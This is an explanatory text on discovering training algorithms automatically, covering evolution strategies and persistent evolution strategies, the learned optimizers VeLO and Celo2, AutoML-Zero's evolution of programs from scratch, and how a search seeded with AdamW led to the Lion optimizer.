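Evolution strategies avoid the product of Jacobians altogether, because they only compare the scores of randomly shifted rules. In the version that most of this work uses, shifts come in opposite pairs:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2M\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\epsilon_i\,\big[L(\phi+\epsilon_i)-L(\phi-\epsilon_i)\big], \qquad \epsilon_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

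- $\epsilon_i$ is a random vector with one number for each weight in the rule, and $\sigma$ sets its typical size.
- $L(\phi+\epsilon_i)$ is the final loss of a training run with the shifted rule, and $L(\phi-\epsilon_i)$ is the final loss with the opposite shift.
- The bracket is positive if the shift made the result worse. Multiplying by $\epsilon_i$ then gives a vector that points towards higher loss, and the outer loop moves the other way.
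- Dividing by $2\sigma^2$ turns the result into a slope, and averaging over $M$ pairs cancels much of the noise that comes from shifting all the weights at once.

Suppose a rule has a single number, $\sigma$ is 0.02, the random shift is also 0.02, and the two runs end with losses of 0.48 and 0.52. The estimate is $0.02\times(-0.04)/(2\times 0.0004) = -1$, which is the slope of the line through the two results.

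On average, the estimator gives the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the loss averaged over all the random shifts, so it copes with jagged surfaces. Metz and colleagues illustrate this with a broad bowl plus a ripple of height 0.1. Squeezing the ripples closer together makes their slopes arbitrarily steep, and a gradient computed by differentiation becomes steadily noisier. Evolution strategies use only the surface's height, which the ripple never changes by more than 0.1, so their noise stays about the same.

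Evolution strategies need many training runs per outer step. In theory, the number of runs also grows with the number of weights in the rule, because each pair of runs yields only one comparison. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) reduced this limitation for large networks by building the noise for each weight matrix from much thinner matrices. This made training billion-parameter models with large populations about a hundred times faster.

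### Persistent evolution strategies

Finishing every training run before changing the rule is slow, but comparing scores after a short segment brings back the short-horizon bias. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) introduces a method that updates the rule after each segment without this bias. Each shifted run continues from one segment to the next, with fresh noise in each, and the method keeps a running total $\xi_i$ of that run's noise. This total replaces the $\epsilon_i$ in front of the bracket in the formula. If noise in the first segment causes a bad loss in the fifth, the estimate accounts for it because the total still includes that noise.

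Vicol and colleagues compare the methods by their costs. Here a full run has $T$ steps, a segment has $K$, and $N$ shifted runs can be spread over separate machines:

| Method | Steps for each outer update | States in memory | Truncation bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full backpropagation | $T$, forwards and back | $T$ | No |
| Truncated backpropagation | $K$, forwards and back | $K$ | Yes |
| Evolution strategies, full runs | $N \times T$, forwards | $N$ | No |
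| Evolution strategies, segments | $N \times K$, forwards | $N$ | Yes |
| Persistent evolution strategies | $N \times K$, forwards | $N$, plus the noise totals | No |

One test used a learned optimizer, with runs of 1,000 steps split into segments of only four steps. Persistent evolution strategies reached lower losses than ordinary evolution strategies on the same segments, and its results varied less between starting points.

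### How VeLO works

VeLO, from 2022, is the largest product of this line of work. Its design has to solve a cost problem, since a learned optimizer runs at every step for every parameter of the model. Metz and colleagues therefore split it into two levels. For each tensor (a block of parameters such as one layer's weight matrix) there is one LSTM with 512 hidden units. It takes in:

- the mean and variance of the tensor's parameters;
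- running averages of the gradient and squared gradient, as in Adam;
- the fraction of training completed;
- the current training loss.

The LSTM outputs the weights of a second, tiny network with two hidden layers of four units each. This small network runs separately on every parameter in the tensor. It takes in features of the parameter's value and recent gradients, and returns the parameter's update. A matrix with a million entries needs a million runs of the tiny network but only one run of the LSTM. The LSTMs for different tensors also exchange a shared signal, so the treatment of one layer can depend on what is happening in the others.

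Metz and colleagues trained VeLO to minimize the final loss of complete training runs, using evolution strategies instead of passing a meta-gradient back through the runs. This took an enormous amount of compute, but it let VeLO learn its own learning-rate schedule, which a short window would distort. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) points out that VeLO needs the total number of steps in advance to know what fraction of training is complete. The training tasks ranged from image classifiers to small language models and even other learned optimizers. Because their losses were on very different scales, the researchers rescaled each task's estimated gradient to length one before averaging. They also began with short runs and small problems and increased both over time.

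More recent optimizers were trained on much shorter segments. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) used persistent evolution strategies with 50-step segments of runs lasting 100 to 2,000 steps. It also left the learning rate and its schedule to the user, so the search no longer had to find these settings, which are the most vulnerable to short-horizon bias.

Yet an unbiased estimator doesn't guarantee enough training on long runs. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* that every inner run starts from an untrained model, so the search keeps repeating early steps that the rule already handles well. Their method saves a run at its lowest loss, just before it stalls or diverges, and often restarts from there. When used aggressively, these restarts made the estimated gradients larger and noisier. To steady the search,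 the team first trained the learned optimizer to imitate a hand-designed one, AdamW or Muon, and gradually withdrew this guidance.

### Evolution against meta-gradients in reinforcement learning

Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared the two signals on the same rule in *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They gave LPG, the forerunner of DiscoRL, two more inputs: how much of the agent's training was complete and how long it would last. A good rule should use this information to explore for longer when there is more time. They trained one version with meta-gradients through a short window of updates, as in the original LPG, and another with evolution strategies that scored the agent's return at the end of its whole training. With evolution strategies, they tested each pair of opposite shifts to the rule's parameters on the same task and recorded only which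 did better, so that tasks with large rewards would not dominate.

On small grid worlds, the meta-gradient version earned lower returns than the evolution strategies version at every training length. The size of its updates changed during training, but in almost the same way in short and long runs. The evolution strategies version kept its agents exploring for longer in longer runs.

This is good evidence against short windows but weaker evidence against meta-gradients, because the two versions differed in window length as well as in how they found the search direction. The task also depended on long-range planning, where short windows do worst. A year later, DiscoRL reached its Atari results with meta-gradients and a longer window. In their 2025 comparison, Goldie and colleagues kept meta-gradients for LPG, mainly for variety, and used evolution strategies for their other network rules.

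### Network weights and programs

A training algorithm can be a neural network without having been found by gradients. VeLO, Celo2 and Learned Policy Optimisation are all networks, but the searches that found them only compared the scores of training runs, as did the searches behind AutoML-Zero and Lion. The clearer difference is between rules stored as network weights and rules stored as programs. Weights can all change by small amounts at once, so a search can combine a few hundred scores into one estimated direction for changing them. A search over programs can't combine scores this way, so it has to pick among the edited programs.

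The representation also affects how fast the search runs. Goldie and colleagues note that all the candidates in evolution strategies perform the same operations with different numbers, so a graphics processor can run them in parallel. Two programs may share hardly any operations, which makes them much harder to run together. Goldie and colleagues therefore left direct program evolution out of their experiments, since testing thousands of programs one by one in reinforcement learning would have taken too much computing time.

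## Can evolution find a learning algorithm from nothing?

A search by random edits makes progress only if some edits improve the score. If it starts from AdamW, most of the program already works, and an edit only has to make it slightly better. In AutoML-Zero, Real and colleagues started from empty programs. They did not supply a neural network or a gradient, so the search had to find both the model and the rule that trains it.

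### Three functions and a small memory

Every candidate is a program with three functions. `Setup` runs once, before training. `Predict` reads the features of an example, such as the pixels of an image, and writes a prediction. `Learn` then reads the right answer and may change anything in memory. The evaluator runs `Predict` and `Learn` in turn on each training example, then runs `Predict` alone on validation examples. The program's score is its median result over several tasks.

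The memory consists of numbered slots for single numbers (`s0`, `s1` and so on), vectors (`v0`, `v1`) and matrices (`m0`, `m1`). The main experiment used 8 number slots, 14 vector slots and 3 matrix slots, all zero at the start. The features arrive in `v0` and the right answer in `s0`, and the value `Predict` leaves in `s1` is the prediction. No slot is reserved for weights or a learning rate, so a matrix acts as a weight matrix only if `Predict` multiplies the features by it and `Learn` adjusts it.

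Each line of code applies one operation and stores the result, as in `s4 = s0 - s1`. Real and colleagues chose the 65 operations by imagining a school curriculum that stops just before calculus. The list includes arithmetic, trigonometry, logarithms, matrix products, averages and random numbers. It leaves out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning, so a program that follows a gradient must contain the formula for that gradient, written out line by line.

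This is still not quite starting from nothing, because people decided that a program should predict, see the answer and then adjust itself, one example at a time.

### Mutation, selection and removal by age

The search keeps a population of programs, typically 100 on each processor core. In every cycle it picks ten at random, copies the best of them, usually mutates the copy and adds it to the population. It then removes the oldest program. There are three kinds of mutation:

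- inserting a random line or deleting one, with deletion twice as likely so that programs don't grow needlessly;
- replacing all the lines of one function with random ones;
- changing one argument of one line, such as the slot it reads or the value of a constant.

*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) introduced regularized evolution, a way to search for neural network designs that removes the oldest candidate from the population instead of the worst. Training is noisy, so a mediocre candidate sometimes gets a high score by luck. If only bad candidates were removed, a lucky one could stay for the whole search and have many descendants. Removing the oldest means that every candidate leaves eventually, so a design lasts only if its copies keep scoring well. In small experiments, this usually produced better networks than removing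 the worst. It also did better on an artificial problem in which noise was the only difficulty.

Many mutations have no effect, for example because the mutated line writes to a slot that no other line reads. The search therefore runs each new program briefly, for ten training and ten validation steps on fixed examples, and condenses the 20 predictions into a fingerprint. If an earlier program had the same fingerprint, the new one gets that program's stored score without a full test. This made the search four times as fast. The duplicate still joins the population, since a later mutation may affect the two programs differently.

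Gillard, Jonany and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Functional Hashing in Automatic Machine Learning*, tested this duplicate check separately by comparing searches with and without it, given equal compute. In AutoML-Zero's space, searches with the check found good programs sooner, and the advantage held on data the search had not used. A small drawback is that an exact copy of a program that scored well by luck inherits that score instead of being evaluated again, which weakens the protection that removal by age provides.

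Tiny proxy tasks and a rule that stops testing weak programs early let each processor core test 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second. In a simplified version of the problem, Real and colleagues ran 30 searches with 1,000 processes each, and the basic method never produced a program that beat a plain neural network. The success rate rose to 53% when they let the processes exchange programs and added the duplicate check, a second set of images and early stopping. This full method succeeded in 10% of searches with 100 processes and in none with ten.

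### One good program in ten million

To measure how rare good programs are, Real and colleagues began with linear regression, where the right answer is a weighted sum of eight features. They made the problem much easier than the full search by allowing only the necessary operations and fixing the number of lines in advance. Even so, only about 1 random program in 10 million did better than a hand-designed linear model trained by gradient descent. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on this problem, and its advantage grew as the problems got harder. In an article about the work, they reported that accurate programs could be as rare as 1 in a trillion and that evolution could be tens of thousands of times faster than random search.

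A rough calculation shows why good programs are so rare. In the full search, `Learn` can use 58 operations and 14 vector slots, so the chance that a random line is exactly `v3 = v2 * v4` is 1 in 58 × 14 × 14 × 14, or about 1 in 160,000. The real odds are better because the choice of slots is partly arbitrary and many other lines would do the same job. But each additional line that a program needs multiplies the odds against it, so good programs quickly become rarer as the shortest solution gets longer.

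Random search has to get all of these lines right at once, but evolution can find them one at a time if the unfinished program already scores better than its rivals. This is roughly what happened in AutoML-Zero, where the first useful programs were linear models with hard-coded weights. Later programs adjusted their weights with a faulty version of gradient descent, which further mutations soon fixed.

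### From fixed weights to backpropagation

Real and colleagues next tried a nonlinear problem. They generated the right answers with a "teacher", a two-layer neural network with random weights, so they knew a good solution existed, but random search no longer found one.

Evolution found one, but the kind of solution depended on how many tasks the search used. With a single task, the best program copied the teacher's formula and wrote the teacher's weights into its code as constants. It had no need to learn, because the same constants were right every time. With 100 tasks there were 100 teachers with different weights, and no single set of constants could fit them all. A program could score well only by working out the weights from each task's examples. The search then found this program, shown here without its comments:

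```
def Setup():
  m1 = gaussian(-1e-10, 9e-09)
  s3 = 4.1
  v4 = gaussian(-0.033, 0.01)

def Predict():
  v6 = dot(m1, v0)
  v7 = maximum(0, v6)
  s1 = dot(v7, v4)

def Learn():
  v3 = heaviside(v6, 1.0)
  s1 = s0 - s1
  s2 = s1 * s3
  v2 = s2 * v3
  v3 = v2 * v4
  m0 = outer(v3, v0)
  m1 = m1 + m0
  v4 = v2 + v4
```

`Setup` fills the weights of the first layer (`m1`) and second layer (`v4`) with small random numbers and sets the learning rate (`s3`) to 4.1. `Predict` is an ordinary two-layer network. It multiplies the features by the first layer's weights, replaces negative values with zero (the ReLU function), and takes a weighted sum of the results.

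`Learn` is backpropagation with one flaw. Its first line computes the derivative of ReLU, which is 1 for each active hidden unit and 0 for the rest. The next two lines calculate the error and multiply it by the learning rate. Multiplying by the active units and then by `v4` passes the error back to the first layer, and the outer product with the features gives the exact change to `m1` required by the chain rule.

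The program updates the second layer incorrectly. The change to each weight in `v4` should be the scaled error times the unit's output, but the program uses the 1 or 0 in place of the output. If two active units have outputs of 0.5 and 2, the program changes both weights by the same amount, although gradient descent would change the second four times as much as the first. Every weight still moves in the right direction because a ReLU output is never negative.

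The result is striking, but people had narrowed the search a lot. They fixed the number of lines in each function and allowed only operations that appear in such a network, so the search had to find how to arrange parts already known to be the right ones.

### Photographs, with fewer hints

For the main experiment, Real and colleagues removed these restrictions. The programs started empty and could vary in length, and `Predict` and `Learn` could each use 58 operations. Each task was to tell apart two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. A random projection reduced each image from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256 so that testing would take less compute. Half of the 10,000 processes worked on handwritten digits instead, for variety. In 13 of 20 searches, the resulting program beat a two-layer neural network on pairs of classes that the search had not used.

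The team then tested the best program on full-size images, after retuning its constants. They gave the two hand-designed baselines as much computing power for tuning as they had used to discover and tune the evolved program.

| Data | Evolved program | Two-layer network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.06% | 82.22% | 77.65% |
| Street-view house numbers (SVHN) | 88.12% | 85.14% | 59.58% |
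| ImageNet, reduced in size | 80.78% | 78.44% | 76.44% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 98.60% | 98.21% | 97.90% |

On CIFAR-10 the gap between the evolved program and the neural network is far larger than the variation between repeated runs. The winner is not a two-layer network. It makes two noisy copies of the image, $x+u$ and $x-u$, where $u$ is random, and computes

$$o = (x+u)^\top W (x-u)$$

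The program's output depends on products of pairs of pixels, which a linear model can't represent. The program also rescales each gradient to length one and makes its final predictions with the sum of all the weight matrices from training, which works like an average.

The code for this last technique relies on the evaluator running `Learn` during training but not during validation. `Predict` ends by replacing the current weights with the sum, and `Learn` begins by putting the current weights back. The two functions alternate during training, so the swap has no effect. During validation, the sum stays in place. Removing this technique lowered accuracy by 4.11 percentage points, more than the program's lead over the neural network.

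All of these techniques resemble ones already published, and Real and colleagues wrote that they had "yet to evolve fundamentally new algorithms". The algorithms used for comparison were also weak by 2020 standards. Good image classifiers used convolution, which applies the same small filter all over an image, and AutoML-Zero's language could not express it. So the experiment is good evidence that evolution can rediscover basic machine learning with few hints, but it doesn't show that evolution can go beyond what people know. After the search, people still had to work out what the code did and repair some evolved programs whose built-in settings failed on larger images.

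### Different tasks, different algorithms

A search might produce learning-rate decay or added noise by chance, so Real and colleagues tested whether particular tasks call for particular techniques. To save computing time, they started this time from the working neural network above. They ran 30 searches with one feature of the task changed and 30 without the change.

| Change to the task | What often evolved | With the change | Without it |
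|---|---|---|---|
| 80 training examples instead of 800 | Random noise inside the network | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 10 passes through the data instead of 100 | A falling learning rate | 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Ten classes instead of two | A learning rate computed from the average weight | 24 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The controls make this some of the most convincing evidence in the paper. Noise makes it harder for a network to memorise a few examples, and a falling learning rate lets it take large steps at first and settle before a short run ends. One program produced that decay with a single line, `s3 = arctan(s3)`, which `Learn` repeats after every example. The arctangent of a positive number is smaller than the number, so the rate falls from 0.37 to about 0.12 after 100 examples and 0.014 after 8,000, the length of the run.

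When the task had ten classes, the search produced algorithms that used the average weight as the learning rate in 24 of 30 runs. Real and colleagues did not know why this worked well.

### Loops, batches and longer programs

AutoML-Zero's language has no loops, and its functions can't call other functions. A network with five layers would need separate lines of code for each layer, and the search would have to find each layer's lines independently. The programs also handle one example at a time, which rules out batch normalization, a common way to rescale a network's internal signals using averages over a batch of examples. Real and colleagues suggested adding loops and function calls.

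In *Discovering Adaptable Symbolic Algorithms from Scratch*, Kelly, Park and colleagues (2023) let programs evolve and call up to six extra functions, each of which runs only when one number in memory is smaller than another. The programs had to control a simulated four-legged robot while one leg, chosen at random, suddenly stopped working. They kept the robot walking, whereas two types of neural network failed to learn to do so. These programs are controllers, not training algorithms, although they adjust their own memory as they run. In a search for optimizers, Chen and colleagues got no improvement from loops, conditionals or new functions and left them out. Optimizers may have less use for these features because a single operation in Chen and colleagues' language already acts on a whole array of weights.

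Most later searches started with more of the program already written, so they had less to find. Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, provided the neural network and gradient descent, and searched only for the loss function, with at most 20 operations. Starting from random formulas and training on two simple games, the search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, which moves each value estimate towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. With only one game, it found a version without the discount, because that game didn't require one.

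They also tried starting from the loss function of DQN, the hand-designed algorithm. This gave 40% higher final performance on five training environments than starting from scratch. One rule they found adds a tenth of the estimated value to DQN's loss, which discourages the overestimates that DQN tends to make. It matched or beat DQN on nearly all the small environments they tested and on four Atari games.

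The case for starting from an existing program is even stronger when the target program is long. *Primer* (So et al., 2021) searched for improvements to the Transformer, the network design behind most language models. It found that 78% of random programs as long as a Transformer became numerically unstable within five minutes of training, so it filled the initial population with copies of the Transformer. An alternative is to start from an almost empty program and have a language model write the edits, as in one of the methods that *RadonBench* (2026) compares on geometry problems.

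Chen and colleagues searched for optimizers, which are much shorter programs than Transformers, and supplied the search with the gradient and operations on whole arrays. Even so, none of the more than two million random programs they tested on a low-compute proxy task came close to AdamW.

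## How did a search that began from AdamW arrive at Lion?

Lion is an optimizer that fits in a few lines of code. At each step it moves every weight by the same distance, apart from weight decay, and the gradients determine only the direction. Chen and colleagues, who published it in 2023, used regularized evolution, as AutoML-Zero had, but filled the starting population with copies of AdamW. The search produced several promising programs, and the researchers picked one and simplified it by hand into the shorter program that became Lion.

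### An optimizer as one function

Each candidate is a single function, `train`, which the training loop calls at every step. It receives the weights `w`, the gradient `g`, two memory variables `m` and `v`, and the current value `lr` of a learning-rate schedule. It returns an update, which the loop subtracts from the weights, along with new values of `m` and `v` for the next step. Both memory variables start at zero, and a program can use them for anything. AdamW also keeps two, so no candidate can need more of this memory than AdamW does.

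Each line of the program applies one function and stores the result. The researchers allowed 45 functions (43 according to an appendix to the paper), mostly ordinary mathematical operations such as `sqrt`, `sign` and `cosh`. One function, `interp(x, y, a)`, returns `(1-a)*x + a*y`. For example, `m = interp(g, m, 0.9)` updates AdamW's running average of the gradient.

Because the gradient was supplied, the search had far less to discover than AutoML-Zero's, but the range of possible discoveries was also narrower. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their format favours programs resembling familiar optimizers and lacks the functions needed to build advanced methods based on the curvature of the loss.

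### Why two million random programs fell short

The AdamW program at the start of the search has nine lines. Suppose we write nine random lines instead, each with one of 45 functions and two arguments, and choose every argument from five variables. Even without counting the constants, there are

$$45^9 \times 5^{18} \approx 3 \times 10^{27}$$

possible programs. Two million samples cover about one in $10^{21}$ of them.

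Good optimizers are rare because the lines of an optimizer depend on one another. Without the line that multiplies the learning rate by 0.001, AdamW's steps would be a thousand times too long. If the square root reads the wrong variable, the step sizes no longer match the gradients. Random search has to get all of this right at once, while a search from AdamW starts with a working program.

Because the search started from AdamW, Chen and colleagues checked whether it had merely tuned AdamW's constants to suit the test. They ran another search that could change only the constants and gave it four times as much compute. The full search clearly beat both this search and a random search that also had four times the compute. So, at least on the proxy task, changing the program's structure produced gains that tuning the constants could not.

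### Edits, restarts and useless lines

The search runs in the same cycles as AutoML-Zero. It keeps a population of 1,000 programs, and in each cycle only two compete to be copied. Its edits are also like AutoML-Zero's, except that none replaces a whole function.

Searches from the same starting point gave very different results because the edits are random. The team therefore ran five searches from AdamW to improve the chance of finding a good program. A search's scores levelled off after about 300,000 programs, but starting another search from the best program so far raised them further.

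Each edit affects only one line, but a useful change may need two or more edits. Suppose the search inserts `a = m*m` into AdamW. The score stays the same because no other line uses `a`. If a second edit then changes `sqrt(v)` to `sqrt(a)`, AdamW's division becomes `m / sqrt(m*m)`, which is always plus or minus one. The second edit depends on the first, so Chen and colleagues let programs carry lines that have no effect. By the end of a search, these made up about 70% of all lines.

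### Checking programs without running them

Testing every useless line and repeated program would waste a lot of computing time. Before any training, the system therefore goes through each new program using simple stand-ins for the real arrays, a step Chen and colleagues call abstract execution.

- **Finding errors.** The stand-ins contain only the type and shape of each variable, which is enough to catch, say, an array where a function needs a single number. If a program is invalid, the system edits the parent again until it gets a valid one. Without this check, invalid programs overwhelmed the search.
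- **Finding duplicates.** The system gives every input and function a code, or hash, and combines the codes line by line. Two programs that do the same calculation with different variable names get the same final code, so the second can reuse the first one's score. Near the end of a search, about 89% of new programs matched an earlier one.
- **Finding useless lines.** The system traces which lines the outputs depend on and ignores the others, which makes programs about three times shorter on average.

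Because of the duplicate check, a search that generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs had to train models with only 20,000 to 30,000 of them. The whole project used about 3,000 chip-days.

The hash records how a program calculates its result, so different calculations that always give the same answer, such as `sqrt(m*m)` and `abs(m)`, get different hashes. AutoML-Zero's fingerprint, which compared predictions, could have matched them. In the search for Lion, people had to spot such identities themselves.

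### Small tasks and meta-overfitting

The remaining programs still had to be tested in training runs, so these runs had to use little compute. For images, each candidate trained a three-layer vision Transformer (ViT) on a tenth of ImageNet, with the images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. A ViT is a Transformer that reads an image as a sequence of patches. For language, each candidate trained a two-layer Transformer on sequences of 32 tokens, with a vocabulary of 3,000. A test took up to 20 minutes on one of Google's TPU chips, and the score was the model's performance on validation data.

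Training the models that people want can take more than 10,000 times as much compute as the proxy task, and days on 512 newer chips. A rule that does best in a twenty-minute test may not do best on those models. To see how often this happened, Chen and colleagues tracked their searches on a second task about 500 times larger than the proxy. In one search, results on the larger task began to worsen after only 15% of the run, while the proxy score kept rising. In another, this meta-overfitting began after 90%.

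Half of the 50 searches meta-overfitted early, but some did so much later, and these tended to find better rules for the larger task. This is partly expected, since a search that improves on both tasks for longer has more time to find a good rule. Still, researchers can use how late searches meta-overfit to choose among them.

A rule can suit a small task for reasons as simple as the length of the training runs. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a separate evolutionary search that used runs of only 500 steps. Its best optimizer averaged gradients over a shorter period than Adam does, which the paper suggests may help in short runs but needs testing in longer ones. Any search that selects by score on one small task can have this problem, even if it doesn't evolve programs. *Practical tradeoffs between memory, compute, and performance in learned optimizers* (2022) reports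 meta-overfitting in optimizers made of network weights. It also found signs of it in a hand-designed optimizer when the best settings from a random search on one task were used on others.

### A funnel of larger tasks

The team addressed this by testing promising programs on a series of larger tasks, a procedure they call funnel selection. They first made a task about ten times larger than the proxy, with a bigger model and more training steps. Only programs that beat the baseline on this task moved on to a task a hundred times larger than the proxy. This eliminated most weak candidates before the tests that needed the most compute.

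The funnel removes programs that have meta-overfitted but doesn't stop the search from producing them, so it can succeed only if the search has also found programs that work at larger scale. Even the task a hundred times larger may be a hundred times smaller than a full-size training run, so the rule still had to be tested at full size.

Shorter searches tended to find simple variants of AdamW, some of which resembled optimizers that people had already invented. When the proxy task had less training data, the search was more likely to find rules that guard against overfitting. One of these set the strength of weight decay from the product of the weights and the gradient. Chen and colleagues chose the program behind Lion because it did well both in the search and on the larger tasks, and because it was simple and saved memory, two qualities that the search scores did not measure.

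### The program that evolution found

Here is the program before anyone simplified it, with long constants shortened and comments added:

```
def train(w, g, m, v, lr):
  g = clip(g, lr)
  m = clip(m, lr)               # no effect
  v845 = sqrt(0.627)            # no effect
  v968 = sign(v)                # no effect
  v968 = v - v                  # no effect
  g = arcsin(g)
  m = interp(g, v, 0.89999998)
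  v1 = m * m
  v = interp(g, m, 1.109133)
  v845 = tanh(v845)             # no effect
  lr = lr * 0.000217
  update = m * lr
  v1 = sqrt(v1)
  update = update / v1
  wd = lr * 0.460
  v1 = square(v1)               # no effect
  wd = wd * w
  m = cosh(update)
  lr = tan(1.457)               # no effect
  update = update + wd
  lr = cos(v845)                # no effect
  return update, m, v
```

Eight of the 21 lines before the `return` have no effect on the outputs, and abstract execution removes them automatically. The variable names are misleading because they come from AdamW and evolution changed what they hold. `v` carries the memory from one step to the next, and `m` is a temporary mixture of that memory and the new gradient.

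The central change is in the division. The program squares `m`, takes the square root and divides `m` by the result. Since the square root of $m^2$ is the absolute value of $m$,

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2}} = \frac{m}{|m|} = \operatorname{sign}(m)$$

which is $+1$ for any positive number and $-1$ for any negative one. AdamW also divides by a square root, but there the root contains an average of squared gradients from many steps, so the size of the update varies. In the evolved program the same number appears above and below, and its size cancels. The list of functions already included `sign`, and the raw program even calls it, but only on a line that has no effect.

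The two interpolations are harder to read. The simplified version in the paper gives their constants as 0.899 and 1.109. The first mixes the gradient with the memory:

$$m = 0.101\,g + 0.899\,v$$

The second has a constant above 1, so instead of landing between $g$ and $m$ it goes past $m$, away from $g$. Substituting the first equation into it gives

$$v_{\text{new}} = -0.109\,g + 1.109\,m \approx 0.003\,g + 0.997\,v$$

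The overshoot removes nearly all of the current gradient from the memory. The two lines together therefore compute an ordinary running average with a decay of 0.997, much slower than AdamW's 0.9. Chen and colleagues rounded the two constants to 0.9 and 1.1 and used their product, 0.99, in Lion.

The researchers describe this as an equivalent form, but the rounding changes it noticeably. A running average with decay $d$ has a memory of roughly $1/(1-d)$ steps, which is about 330 steps for 0.997 and 100 for 0.99. The raw program's unrounded constants give a decay of 0.998 and a memory of about 560 steps, so Lion has a much shorter memory than the program that won the search. This may well have been an improvement, since they later found that a shorter memory made training more stable, and used 0.98 for language models.

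### What people changed by hand

Removing the useless lines was automatic. The other changes needed a person:

- They deleted the `cosh` line. The automatic check had kept it because the program returns `m`, but the next step overwrites `m` before any useful line reads it.
- They deleted `clip` and `arcsin` after seeing no loss of quality without them.
- They replaced the squaring, square root and division with `sign`.
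- They merged the two interpolations that update the memory into one, so that Lion needs only one memory variable.
- They turned the constants for the learning rate and weight decay into settings for the user to choose.

These changes have different justifications. Algebra alone shows that `cosh` does nothing and that the division gives a sign. The `arcsin` function hardly changes small numbers (the arcsine of 0.1 is about 0.1002), so removing it should make little difference if the clipped gradients are small. But `clip` limits the gradient's overall length, so a batch with an unusually large gradient counts for less in the memory. Removing it changes the algorithm, and the justification for that was a test result.

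### One step of Lion

With $\alpha$ for the learning rate and $\lambda$ for the strength of weight decay, Lion is

$$c_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\left(\operatorname{sign}(c_t) + \lambda\,\theta_t\right)$$

$$m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t$$

where $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$ by default. The momentum $m$ is a long running average of the gradient. To choose a direction, Lion mixes it with the current gradient and keeps only the sign. It then updates the momentum separately, giving the current gradient a much smaller share.

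If a weight's momentum is 0.5 and the new gradient is $-4$, the mixture is $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times (-4) = 0.05$, so the sign is $+1$ and Lion lowers the weight by $\alpha$. If the gradient is $-5$ instead, the mixture is $-0.05$, so the sign is $-1$ and Lion raises the weight by $\alpha$. This small change in the gradient reverses the step but barely affects the new momentum, which is 0.455 in the first case and 0.445 in the second.

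AdamW would take a very small step in either case, since the mixture is close to zero compared with the recent gradients. Lion takes a full step however weak the evidence for the direction is. Its updates are therefore larger overall than AdamW's and need a smaller learning rate. Weight decay is also multiplied by the learning rate, so $\lambda$ has to increase to keep the same effect. The documentation of Optax, an optimizer library, recommends a learning rate 3 to 10 times smaller than AdamW's and weight decay 3 to 10 times larger. Evolution had already moved in this direction, cutting the constant for the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.000217 and raising the one for weight decay from 0.01 to 0.46. *Lion Secretly Solves a Constrained Optimization*, a later paper by a different team (Chen, Liu and colleagues), showed that weight decay also limits the size of each weight to $1/\lambda$.

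People had already designed a sign-based optimizer, signSGD, mainly to reduce communication between machines training the same model, and it also has a version with momentum. The separate search in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* also produced a sign-based optimizer, though one that kept some of Adam's adaptive terms. Lion's less familiar feature is that it uses one constant to compute the step and another to update the momentum.

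Chen and colleagues tested whether Lion's two separate constants mattered by setting both to the same value. On ImageNet with strong data augmentation (random changes to the training images), the vision Transformer ViT-B/16 reached 79.54% accuracy with both at 0.9 and 79.90% with both at 0.99, compared with 80.12% for AdamW and 80.77% for Lion. Taking the sign of ordinary momentum was therefore worse than AdamW, while using separate constants was better. PowerSign, from the earlier search by Bello and colleagues, reached 78.95%.

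### The gains reported in 2023

The original tests covered image recognition, image generation and language, and the researchers tuned the learning rate and weight decay for both Lion and its competitors. These are some of their results from training on ImageNet, averaged over three runs:

| Model | AdamW | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, a vision Transformer | 75.48% | 77.44% |
| ViT-B/16 with strong augmentation | 80.12% | 80.77% |
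| ViT-S/16, a smaller vision Transformer | 76.12% | 76.70% |
| ResNet-50, a convolutional network | 76.34% | 76.45% |

The gain of almost two percentage points on ViT-B/16 is large for a change of optimizer, but it shrinks to 0.65 points with strong augmentation and nearly disappears on ResNet-50. Chen and colleagues suggest that taking the sign adds noise to the updates, and that this noise helps the model do well on new images. In the first comparison, Lion had better test accuracy than AdamW but a higher training loss (0.75 against 0.61). When Chen and colleagues added random noise to the trained weights, the loss rose to only 1.37 for Lion but to 3.74 for AdamW. The smaller gain with augmentation also fits their explanation, because augmentation too makes the training images harder to memorise, but none of these results show that noise from the sign causes the gain.

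The paper's most striking claim was that Lion reduced the compute needed for pre-training on JFT, a collection of 300 million images, by up to a factor of five. This figure compares models of different sizes, so it doesn't mean that any given model trains five times faster. Lion trained a 305-million-parameter model to 90.43% on a version of the ImageNet test with revised labels, while AdamW trained a 633-million-parameter model for twice as many steps and reached 90.27%. On the original ImageNet labels, the reduction was threefold. With the same model and number of steps, Lion had a useful advantage of between about 0.5 and 0.8 percentage points on those labels.

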